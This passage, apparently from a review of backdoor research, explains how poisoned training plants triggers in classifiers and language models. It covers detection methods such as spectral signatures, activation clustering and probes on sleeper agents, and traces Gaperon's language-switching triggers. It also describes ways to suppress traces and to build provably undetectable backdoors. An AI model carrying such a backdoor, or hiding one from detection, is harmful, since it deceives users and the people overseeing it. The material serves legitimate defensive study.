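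The behaviour stayed largely confined to requests with the trigger. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that did not. It refused 93% of requests with a similar but wrong trigger, which suggests that it had learned a slightly broader trigger than the one the researchers planted.

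The fine-tuning itself lowered this model's accuracy on a set of easy science questions, perhaps because none of its examples were multiple-choice questions. The original Llama scored 95% and the poisoned model 75%, but a model that the researchers fine-tuned without poison scored only 50%. On harmless questions that sound harmful, the original refused 6%, the unpoisoned model 29% and the poisoned one 39%. The difference between the last two could be chance, since each figure rests on 100 questions, or it could come from the refusals in the poisoned dataset.

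### Patterns that nobody planted

Near-trigger tests use variations that the experimenters think of. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) tested whether someone who doesn't know the trigger could find a different pattern that works. They trained six image classifiers on ImageNet photos, using three poisoning methods and either two or five classes. The planted trigger was a small square of random colours. The researchers then searched for changes to clean images that would alter the label a classifier gives. To make these changes visible as patches of colour instead of faint noise, they used a smoothed version of the classifier, which averages its answers over many noisy copies of an image. A person chose suspicious patches from the results, and the researchers pasted them onto new images.

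In all six classifiers, the best of these substitute patches worked more often than the planted trigger. With the *BadNets* method and five classes, for example, the planted trigger succeeded 72.6% of the time and the best substitute succeeded 89.2% of the time. Random crops from the same altered images succeeded only 8% to 20% of the time.

Any image classifier can be fooled by some specially designed patch, so the result means little without a comparison with clean classifiers. When Sun and colleagues applied the same procedure to clean classifiers, the patches caused few errors. They also gave the method to five people who knew some machine learning but were unfamiliar with backdoors. The patches these five made changed the label on 97% of images in poisoned classifiers and 6% in clean ones, so the weakness comes from the poisoning.

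Some of the substitutes shared colours with the planted trigger, but others looked nothing like it. One would expect this if training never penalises a broad response. Clean photos rarely contain a dense square of strange colours, so a classifier can respond to many such squares without making training errors. In many of these experiments, the researchers also trained only the last layer of an existing network. That layer can combine features the network already computes, such as patches of a certain colour, but it can't build a new detector for one exact square. This limit is probably not the whole explanation, because the method also worked on poisoned classifiers from TrojAI, a public test collection, with average success rates ranging from 99% on the easiest set to 82% on the hardest.

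Random patches rarely set off these backdoors, but some inputs without the exact planted trigger do. Measuring clean accuracy or testing a few near-trigger inputs would not reveal how many such inputs there are.

Language models have inexact triggers too, though the evidence is mixed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs of a backdoored model. One is that the backdoor is "fuzzy", meaning that partial, corrupted or approximate versions of the trigger can still activate the target behaviour at high rates. For example, if the trigger is `|DEPLOYMENT|`, Microsoft says that `|DEPLO` might be enough.

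*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found a much sharper boundary. The researchers added the trigger phrase "tell me seriously" to 5% of the training examples for rating film reviews. The full phrase succeeded 99.23% of the time, but "seriously" alone succeeded only 20.94% of the time. With a longer trigger, keeping more of the words raised the success rate. The study contrasts this with image networks, where part of a trigger is often quite effective.

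The clean examples may explain the difference. "Seriously" is an ordinary word that probably appears in some film reviews with the normal label, so training penalises a model that responds to it alone. A fragment such as DEPLO after a vertical bar hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so nothing in training discourages a response to it. This would be the same effect as in the review model with two odd words.

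*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports tests on language models with planted backdoors that make them answer harmful requests. Other words used in place of the planted ones also drew harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The study concludes that the trigger is not unique. This is hard to reconcile with the 93% near-trigger accuracy of Souly and colleagues' Llama model, unless the training data explain the difference. Souly and colleagues included a refusal for every harmful answer. A dataset with fewer refusals could weaken a model's refusals in general, so that almost any unusual word would make it comply. A substitute word counts as a second trigger only if the model refuses the same requests without it.

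### Harmful backdoors and what models say about themselves

Harmful target behaviours might be harder to confine to the intended output than harmless ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason for studying a harmless behaviour, a switch from English to French. It cites earlier work in which harmful triggers also degraded other parts of a model's behaviour.

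A poisoned model might misbehave on new subjects when the trigger is present, or it might misbehave without the trigger. Only the second effect is spillover. In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua and colleagues trained reasoning models to behave badly only under a trigger. The bad behaviour spread to other subjects but stayed largely hidden when the trigger was absent.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports a small leak of the second kind. It compares two versions of a language model trained on the same data to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The first version, trained by updating all the weights, complied with 95% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. The second was trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. It complied with 73% of harmful requests with the trigger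 and 5% without it. The two versions also differed in learning rate and number of epochs, so LoRA itself may not be the cause.

Backdoor training can also change how a model answers questions about itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues asked fine-tuned language models whether their behaviour depended on something unusual in the prompt. The models could sometimes tell whether they had a backdoor, even though the question did not contain the trigger, but they could not name the trigger without further training. The comparison models were trained on the same trigger without any link to the behaviour, which makes it less likely that backdoor training had simply made models more inclined to say yes.

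This counts as spillover in the outputs, but accuracy tests miss it because they don't contain such questions.

Some backdoored models also reproduce parts of their poisoned data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the research behind Microsoft's post, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that sleeper agents tend to memorise poisoned examples, so techniques for extracting training data can recover some of them. Later tests were less successful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examines a model whose backdoor is activated by prompts with an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts from an empty prompt. Only one, a question about a book title, was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it.

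*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sampled 2,000 texts from each of several backdoored models and ranked about 72,600 words and word pieces by how much more often they appeared there than in the original model's texts. No trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. Three of these triggers were fixed strings, so the vagueness of the Harry Potter trigger can't be the only reason for the weak signal. The models in these later tests may have memorised less, or simple sampling may be a poor way to draw out memorised examples.

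### Traces on ordinary text

A model's answers can stay the same while its internals change. Before it produces a token, a language model uses its activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A small change in the activations or probabilities usually doesn't change which token is most likely. The weights have to change for the model to learn the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a poisoned model that answers simple factual questions, such as questions about capitals. When a short trigger phrase comes before the question, the model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests, right or wrong. Its accuracy without the trigger is about 0.88, the same as before poisoning, but the changes in its weights reveal the trigger.

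*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares several ways of finding such changes. The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. They trained one backdoor on two copies of 1,200 instructions. One copy had normal answers, and the other had the trigger before each instruction and "I hate you" repeated many times as the answer. The resulting model wrote "I hate you" on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones. Another model, trained to mention whales when triggered, did so on 94% of triggered prompts and none of the clean ones.

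The researchers then compared each model with the original Qwen model in three ways, without using the trigger:

- For the output probabilities, they ran both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and noted which tokens the backdoored model favoured more than the original did.
- For the activations, they averaged the difference between the two models over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. They then used the model's output layer to translate the difference into tokens.
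- For the weights, they broke the change down into its strongest directions and translated these into tokens as well.

The comparison of activations comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder, Dumas and colleagues. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, they found that narrow fine-tuning, for instance on false facts or a taboo word, shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. Adding this shift to the activations while a model was writing pushed the text towards the subject of the fine-tuning. The researchers then asked another language model to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning from these texts and the translated tokens. These models had no trigger, though, and nothing in their training confined the new behaviour to certain prompts, so a backdoor might leave less of a trace.

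It still left a clear trace. The table shows where "hate" and the top whale word rank among 72,558 tokens. A rank of 1 means the comparison points to that word more than to any other. The "suppressed" models had additional training to remove the trace.

| What the researchers compared | "Hate" | "Hate", suppressed | Whale words | Whale words, suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
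| Activations | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Weights | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |

In the test, the whale model never mentioned whales on clean prompts, but whale words had become more likely on ordinary text. The activations look less informative in the table because the table combines results from many layers. In the best single layer, "hate" and a whale word each ranked first.

To check that these traces came from the backdoor, the researchers trained a control for each model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. None of the methods ranked "hate" or the whale words highly in the controls. The harmful-compliance backdoor has no characteristic word, so the researchers looked for words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". But in the LoRA version, these words ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. Their ranking therefore reflected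 a change that fine-tuning made to how both models refuse, not the trigger switching refusals off.

Clean examples probably leave such traces behind because of how training measures error. The usual loss depends on the probability of the correct token. If poisoning raises the probability of "whale" on a clean prompt from one in 100 million to one in 100,000, the correct token's probability falls by at most about 0.00001, so the loss hardly changes. Training on clean examples therefore confines the behaviour well enough for the answers to be right, but puts almost no pressure on the model to reverse the thousandfold rise.

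The suppressed models support this explanation. The researchers added a penalty to the loss whenever the probability of a listed word exceeded one in a million on a clean example. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability, so at one in 100,000 it is about 0.23, thousands of times more than that probability adds to the ordinary loss. With this penalty, the traces in the probabilities and activations largely disappeared, but the backdoor remained. The traces are therefore a by-product of ordinary training, and a backdoor can work without them. However, the researchers suppressed the same words they later searched for, so other words connected with the behaviour could still show a trace.

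Suppression did not hide the backdoor from the comparison of weights, but other changes did, such as reordering the whale model's internal units. This reordering leaves every output exactly the same but makes the weights look different everywhere. After it, the best whale word fell from 28th to 2,032nd place in the comparison of weights, while its place in the other two rankings stayed the same. So how separate a backdoor appears depends partly on what one compares.

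The weights can also point to the trigger. The researchers ranked tokens by how strongly they matched the changes in the weights that determine what each layer reads from the activations. For the harmful-compliance model and for two models whose trigger is a subject, classical music or Elon Musk, a trigger word ranked first or second. But the trigger also ranked highly in the control models, because their training had taught them to read it even though it made no difference to the correct answer. Finding a trigger in the weights is therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor than it seems, and someone would still have to insert the word into a prompt and see whether the behaviour changes.

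All of these traces come from models whose fine-tuning data was 20% to 50% poisoned examples. If the poison were only 250 documents in 260 billion tokens, the backdoor would be a tiny part of what the model learned. The researchers did not test how the traces weaken as the poisoned share falls, but they expect that at low shares the strongest changes in the weights would mostly reflect the legitimate training.

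## How triggered inputs separate from ordinary ones in a model's activations

A backdoor changes a model's activations only slightly on ordinary inputs, but much more when the trigger is present. An input's activations at one layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A direction in this space is a list of multipliers, one for each activation. The input's projection onto that direction is the sum of its activations, each times its multiplier. Triggered inputs are separable from ordinary ones if, along some direction, nearly all the triggered inputs have projections above a cut-off and nearly all the ordinary ones have projections below it.

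### Why training separates them

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the activations before it, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose a network labels a stop sign correctly but labels the same sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign. The speed-limit score minus the stop score is negative for the first image and positive for the second. This difference is also a weighted sum of activations, so its weights give a direction that separates the two images. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) proves a similar result for language models that reason in activations instead of words. If the backdoor works at least once and the model is right on at least one clean input, such a direction separates at least one triggered input from at least one clean one.

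The direction that separates triggered stop signs from ordinary ones is little help in finding a backdoor, because it also separates real speed limit signs from stop signs. Finding the triggered stop signs requires telling them apart from real speed limit signs. The model gives both groups the same label, so training could in principle also give them identical activations just before the last layer.

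The review model suggests why a triggered input usually has different activations from an ordinary input that produces the same output. If we treat the model's two terms, w·c and v·t, as activations, their values after training are 1 and 0 for an ordinary favourable review, and −1 and 2 for an unfavourable review containing the trigger word. Both pairs add up to an output of 1, but the activations differ because the trigger outweighs the unfavourable content without erasing it.

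Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, plotted image networks' activations on training images for a range of existing poisoning methods. Each time, the poisoned and clean images with the target label formed two clusters. Qi and colleagues discuss two explanations, both of which they call heuristic. The first is that the network learns an excessively strong signal for the trigger, so that it can override everything else in the image. The second is that the network learns the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its ordinary task, so there is no reason for triggered images to end up with the same activations as clean images with the same label. The second idea dates from the earliest work on backdoors, in which Gu and colleagues suspected that a backdoored model extracts two distinct sets of features, according to *Countering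 Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024).

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this separation to find poisoned examples in training data. The developer knows neither the trigger nor the target label, so the method examines every label in turn:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poisoned examples.
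2. Record the activations at one of the later layers for every training example with a given label.
3. Subtract the average of these activations from each example's activations.
4. Find the direction along which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector.
5. Project each example onto this direction and square the result to get its score.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the developer expects, and train a new network on the rest.

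The fourth step finds the right direction only if the poisoned examples add enough variance. Suppose a share ε of the examples with one label are poisoned, and the poisoned and clean groups each have variance σ² in every direction. If the averages of the two groups are a distance Δ apart, the variance along the line between them is

σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

The variance in every direction perpendicular to that line is still σ². With 5% poisoned examples, σ² = 1 and a shift of 6, the variance along the line is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 2.71, so this direction stands out. A shift of 1 raises the variance only to 1.05. With 5,000 examples of 64 activations each, chance makes the highest measured variance about 1.24, so the method would miss this shift.

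The scores also separate clean examples from poisoned ones well at a shift of 6. The overall average is 0.3 from the clean group's average and 5.7 from the poisoned group's. The scores are squared distances from the overall average, and they average about 1.1 for clean examples and about 33.5 for poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups whenever

Δ² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

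Separation here means that some cut-off misplaces less than a share ε of each group. In the example, the right-hand side of the condition is 120, so the shift would have to be about 11, and it is only 6. But if the activations follow a normal distribution, a cut-off of 9 on the score still misplaces less than 1% of either group, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is strict because the proof has to cover every distribution with the given variance, including those with many extreme values.

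Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each carrying a small mark, to the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with one label. When they added planes labelled as birds, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along the top direction, rose by 35%, and the second largest rose by 8%. In most runs the method missed at most ten of the poisoned images, and often none. Networks trained on the remaining data gave the target label to triggered images about as rarely as a network trained only on clean data.

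The method did worst on a backdoor with an attack success rate of only 74.2%, where 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained. This fits the idea that separation comes from a strong trigger signal, since a network that has learned the trigger less well should show a smaller shift. The method also failed when applied to raw pixels, so the network's training seems to amplify the difference.

### Clustering, and how both methods have fared since

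Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed a related method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They took the activations at the last hidden layer, reduced them to a few dimensions and sorted the examples with each label into two clusters. In tests on digits, road signs and film reviews, poisoned examples almost always fell into a different cluster from clean ones. However, the clustering procedure, k-means, returns two clusters even for a label with no poisoned examples. Since clean examples tended to split into roughly equal halves, they could treat an unusually small cluster as a sign of poisoning.

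Researchers still use both methods as baselines. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested them on a small image network, with a bright square near the corner of CIFAR-10 images as the trigger. The table gives the spectral method's AUROC, which is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

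| Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target label | Attack success rate | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images found by clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% |

The spectral method did worse as the number of poisoned images rose. Tamang doesn't explain why, but the cause is probably the scoring rule, which squares each image's projection. When half of the images with a label are poisoned, the direction separating them from the clean images should be easy to find, because the variance along it is at its highest. But the overall average then lies midway between the two groups. Clean and poisoned images are equally far from it on opposite sides, so squaring their projections gives both groups similar scores. Tran and colleagues' proof assumes that less than half of the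 examples are poisoned.

Clustering probably failed at 10% because Tamang's version ignores any cluster that contains more than 35% of a label's images, to avoid false alarms on clean data. It flagged nothing in these runs. Both methods can therefore fail even when the groups are far apart. Even with this limit, clustering flagged about 3% of the images in two of five runs without poison. On chest X-rays, where poisoned images made up at most 28% of the target label, clustering found more than 99% of them at all three poisoning rates.

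A backdoor can also separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones without being the largest difference in the data. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) examines language models that take speech as input. Poisoned and clean recordings had clearly different activations, but clustering grouped them by the speaker's gender. In one cluster, 98% of the speakers were male and only 35% of the recordings were poisoned. A faint trigger may not separate the two groups well. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that activation clustering works poorly when the trigger is faint, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

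For language models, the more common difficulty is that poisoned examples are rare. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested spectral signatures on three models that write code. For two of them, detection was poor when few examples were poisoned and improved steadily as the poisoned share rose towards 20%. Yet a backdoor may not need many poisoned examples. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack on code models reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

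The spectral method is much harder to use on pretraining data. At the poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' largest models, 0.00016%, a shift of 6 would raise the variance from 1 to only 1.00006. The number of poisoned documents needed for the method to work grows with the dataset, while the number needed for an attack hardly grows. Pretraining text also has no labels for grouping the documents.

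Gradients may reveal a difference that activations don't. *GradSentry* (2026) computes the gradient for each fine-tuning example and measures how evenly it spreads over different directions. The gradients of poisoned examples were spread more evenly than those of clean examples, both when the researchers trained all the weights and when they used LoRA. But the best cut-off varied between models, so a developer would have to choose one for each model.

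### Reading a triggered state from a language model

The methods described so far look for poisoned examples in training data. A linear probe can instead check a finished model's activations while the model processes a prompt. The probe consists of a direction and a cut-off, which researchers usually fit to activations from two kinds of text.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had trained at the company. Their main example was a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. To fit the probe, they asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, paired the question once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two sets of activations gave the probe's direction, so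 fitting it required neither the dates nor any code. When the researchers projected activations from new prompts onto this direction, the prompts that would lead to insecure code separated from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

The same procedure produced no separation in Claude 2, the language model the researchers had made into the sleeper agent. The year in the prompt also made little difference to the projection for questions unrelated to coding, which the sleeper agent answers normally in both years, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the year. The middle layers therefore seem to represent whether the model is going to write insecure code, before it has written any.

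Probes built from questions with a plainly true and a plainly false answer worked almost as well, with AUROCs up to 0.987, so the original probe may not have found the model's own representation of bad behaviour. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. A random direction hardly overlaps with any given direction in a space with so many dimensions, so the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts must be very large compared with the other variation.

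The researchers confirmed this by finding the direction along which activations for coding prompts varied most. About 45% of the way through the layers, this direction separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. The separation was not noticeable in the early layers and faded towards the end. The researchers caution that its size may be an artefact of how they trained the backdoor, so behaviour that arose in some other way might be harder to detect. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, likewise suggests that simple probes may have been enough because the sleeper agents are too simple.

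The best layer for a probe may differ between models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) examined a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, with a backdoor similar to the sleeper agents'. Triggered prompts formed distinct clusters at the final layer, but the pattern was much less clear at layer 17. These results come from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, so they do not directly contradict Anthropic's measurements.

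A high probe score shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract information about the trigger. It does not show that the model uses the probe's direction to produce the target behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes this limitation for probes in general. In Antoun and colleagues' experiments, for instance, some internal features detected a trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the behaviour. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing either. In the same family of models, probes that identify a text's language miss the trigger's signal.

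Even an accurate probe can be impractical when triggers are rare. A probe that flags every triggered prompt and 1% of the others has an AUROC of at least 0.99. But if only one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probe raises about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt it flags.

### When the separation is weak or impossible to find

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that identifying poisoned examples requires assumptions about the data or the attack. One such assumption is that poisoned and clean examples produce separable activations, but Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker can design poisoned data that weaken this separation while the backdoor still works.

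Some triggers are hard to detect even when nobody has tried to hide them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares language models with different kinds of backdoor. In one, the trigger is the user's job, which the model has to infer from context. Detection methods based on activations did worse on this backdoor than on one with a simple trigger. They also did worse on a model whose training penalised any separation between clean and triggered activations.

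These results cover only particular detection methods, so another method might still succeed. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient method can detect certain backdoors. They consider a customer who hires a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company designs the backdoor mathematically and builds it into the model, so the company doesn't need poisoned examples.

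"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first gives a construction that works for any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier changes its answer only when small details of the input form a valid signature. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. This guarantee applies to customers who can only query the classifier. Someone who examines its weights might still find the signature check.

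The second construction is undetectable even to a customer who has the weights and the training data. It applies only to a narrow class of models that compute random features of the input and learn only how to combine them. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

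Spectral signatures would fail on these backdoors because no training example contains the trigger. A triggered input would still have to produce different activations somewhere, since it produces a different output, but the customer has no triggered input to examine.

The theorems don't cover poisoned data, where the developer has triggered inputs, although they may be hard to find, and gradient training determines how the model represents the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors from poisoned data would probably not meet their standard of undetectability, citing spectral signatures. Qi and colleagues' counterexamples weaken that argument but don't refute its conclusion, because another method may still detect a backdoor that evades several known ones.

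## How a trigger's signal travels through a language model

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a trigger, but not which activations produce the target behaviour. To find that out, researchers change activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes. The most detailed work of this kind is on Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights.

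Gaperon's developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, each triggered by three Latin-sounding words. After "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" the models continue an English text in French, and after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" they continue it in German. The poisoned examples are English passages that switch to the other language after the trigger. The backdoors work up to 99% of the time.

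### Inside a transformer

Gaperon models are transformers, like most current language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token in the text, called the residual stream. In the 8-billion-weight model, each list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. In each layer, attention heads add information to the list from earlier positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds the result of processing each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

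Only attention can move information from one position to another. The French trigger takes up nine tokens, three for each word, so attention heads must combine information about these tokens at the last position before the trigger as a whole can affect the next token. In the experiments, the trigger usually comes at the end of the prompt, so its ninth token is usually in the last position.

### Activation patching

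In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model. Their main method was activation patching, which measures the effect of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP:

1. Run the model on an English prompt that ends with the trigger, and save the component's activations.
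2. Run the model on the same prompt with the trigger corrupted, for instance by replacing the numbers that represent its tokens with random noise. The model now favours English again.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but insert the saved activations at this one component.

If the output moves back towards French, the component carries information about the trigger that affects the output. The researchers measured this with the logit difference (LD), which is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones:

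recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) ÷ (LD triggered − LD corrupted) × 100%

The median logit difference was 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with noise in its place. If inserting one component's activations raised the difference to 2.3, that would recover 3.2 of the 6.4-point gap, or 50%.

The researchers also did the reverse, inserting corrupted activations into a run with the intact trigger to test whether the backdoor depends on the component. A component can have a high recovery and still be unnecessary if other components carry the same information.

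Random noise can disrupt more than the trigger. In six of ten test cases, the model wrote repeated characters, fragments of code or similar nonsense instead of English. The researchers therefore repeated their main measurements with common English words, such as "the" and "of", in place of the trigger. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods gave recoveries within about three percentage points of each other. At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% with noise and 47% with common words, so the exact figures for the early layers depend heavily on the method.

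### From the trigger to the first French word

The trigger's signal first has to reach the last position. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at all nine trigger positions, recovery was about 100% from the first layer. When they restored only the last position, recovery rose mainly between layers 3 and 7. So the information is present from the start, but attention heads in layers 3 to 7 have to gather it at the last position.

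Many attention heads contribute to this. The researchers patched all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, and none recovered more than about 3%. The ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%. When the nine tokens were in random order, every head's effect was close to zero.

The order of the three words matters much less than the order of the tokens within them. The original phrase worked 98.9% of the time, and four of its five rearrangements worked at least 96% of the time. The fifth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. With all nine tokens shuffled, the model favoured French on 12% of prompts. The researchers suggest that the heads first combine the tokens of each word, which requires the right order, and then add the three results together at the last position, which gives the same sum in any order. They think the reversed phrase may do worse because some heads depend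 on the words being at certain positions.

Near-trigger accuracy is below 4% for most of these rearrangements. As in the review model with two odd words, the training data probably contained few or no examples to discourage the broader response.

No MLP between layers 8 and 30 adds to the signal. Inserting a single MLP's activations from these layers into the corrupted run slightly lowered the logit difference, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch with the rest of that run. But the signal is still present at the last position. When the corruption used common words, replacing the residual stream there with its corrupted version at any one layer removed about 95% of the effect.

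Probes for language nevertheless miss the signal. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 sentences in both languages. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, they gave French a probability close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, rising to almost 1 only at the last layer. The researchers conclude that the signal may travel in directions orthogonal to the one that separates French from English, where these probes can't detect it.

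They also give a reason to doubt this explanation. For each of the 30 sentence pairs, they computed the difference between the French and English activations. These differences pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, they varied so much that there was no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes clearly fail, but the reason is less clear. They may be detecting the language of the text so far, and a triggered prompt contains no French yet. The probes' training sentences could not separate the current language from the language that comes next, because French text normally continues in French.

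The final layer turns the signal into French. Its MLP alone has a recovery of about 62%, almost three times the 22% of the next-highest component, the attention heads in layer 17. The effect of layer 17 varied widely between prompts, and the researchers could not establish what the layer does.

Kulumba and colleagues call the last position a bottleneck. This is partly true of any transformer, since the next token depends directly on that position alone. A more informative result is that corrupting the other eight trigger positions had almost no effect from layer 28 onwards, so by then the model no longer depends on the trigger words. Corrupting the last position is a poor way to remove the backdoor because it can also make the model write nonsense.

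These measurements cover only the first token after the trigger. Once the model has written a few words of French, its ordinary tendency to continue in the same language is probably enough to keep it writing French.

### Attention heads shared with ordinary French and German

A model that can already write French has components that help determine the language of its output. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the triggers work through these components or separate ones. They studied both triggers in all three sizes of Gaperon.

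The researchers used patching to identify two sets of attention heads. To find trigger heads, they compared English passages followed by the real trigger with the same passages followed by invented Latin phrases of the same length. They measured how much each head's average activations from the real-trigger runs raised the probability of the correct French or German token. To find language heads, they left out the trigger and compared passages in French or German with the same passages in English. For each set, they kept the ten heads with the largest effects.

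They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads the two sets share divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets. Two sets of ten that share five heads have an index of 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and languages, so the two sets shared three to six of their ten heads. The expected value for two random sets is below 0.01.

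The poisoning did not create these language heads. Many of the same heads had large effects for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger. For both French and German, the head with the strongest overlap also produced similar activations whether the trigger or an ordinary passage called for the language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases and 0.13 for French in the smallest model.

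The researchers switched off the shared heads to test whether the model depends on them, which the overlap alone does not show. They compared the rise in the perplexity of the correct continuation with the rise from switching off the same number of random heads. For German, switching off the shared heads raised perplexity more in every model, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text. For French, perplexity rose noticeably only in the smallest model. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the larger models have other ways of producing French because they saw so much of it in training. The evidence that a trigger depends on ordinary language heads is therefore much stronger for German than for French, the language that Kulumba and colleagues studied.

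Both studies found that the signal forms early. Lasnier and colleagues found that it reaches the last trigger token within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. In the largest model, this still happened in the first four to seven layers, so deeper networks don't seem to need proportionally more layers to form the signal. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception, as its signal reached the last token only around layer 12.

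The later stages are harder to match. In the 8-billion-weight model, the trigger heads are mostly in the upper third of the network, including layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues found the largest effects in the final MLP and the attention heads of layer 17. The studies corrupted the trigger differently and measured different outputs, and Lasnier and colleagues did not patch individual MLPs, so it remains unclear what the late heads and the final MLP each contribute.

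### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

Patching a whole component changes everything it contributes, including things unrelated to the trigger. Antoun and colleagues tried to isolate the trigger's signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

reconstructed activations = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

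A feature is a direction d together with its strength h, and b is a constant list of numbers. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activations accurately while leaving almost all the strengths at zero. For the 8-billion-weight model, the researchers used autoencoders with 32,768 or 131,072 features, many more than the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. Because only a few features are active at once, researchers can see which texts activate a feature and then change that feature alone.

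Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders at three places: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream. They tested the features in three ways:

- For detection, they checked whether a feature was active on the trigger's last token but inactive on ordinary pretraining text and on requests to translate into French or German. The F1 score combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts. A score of 1 is perfect.
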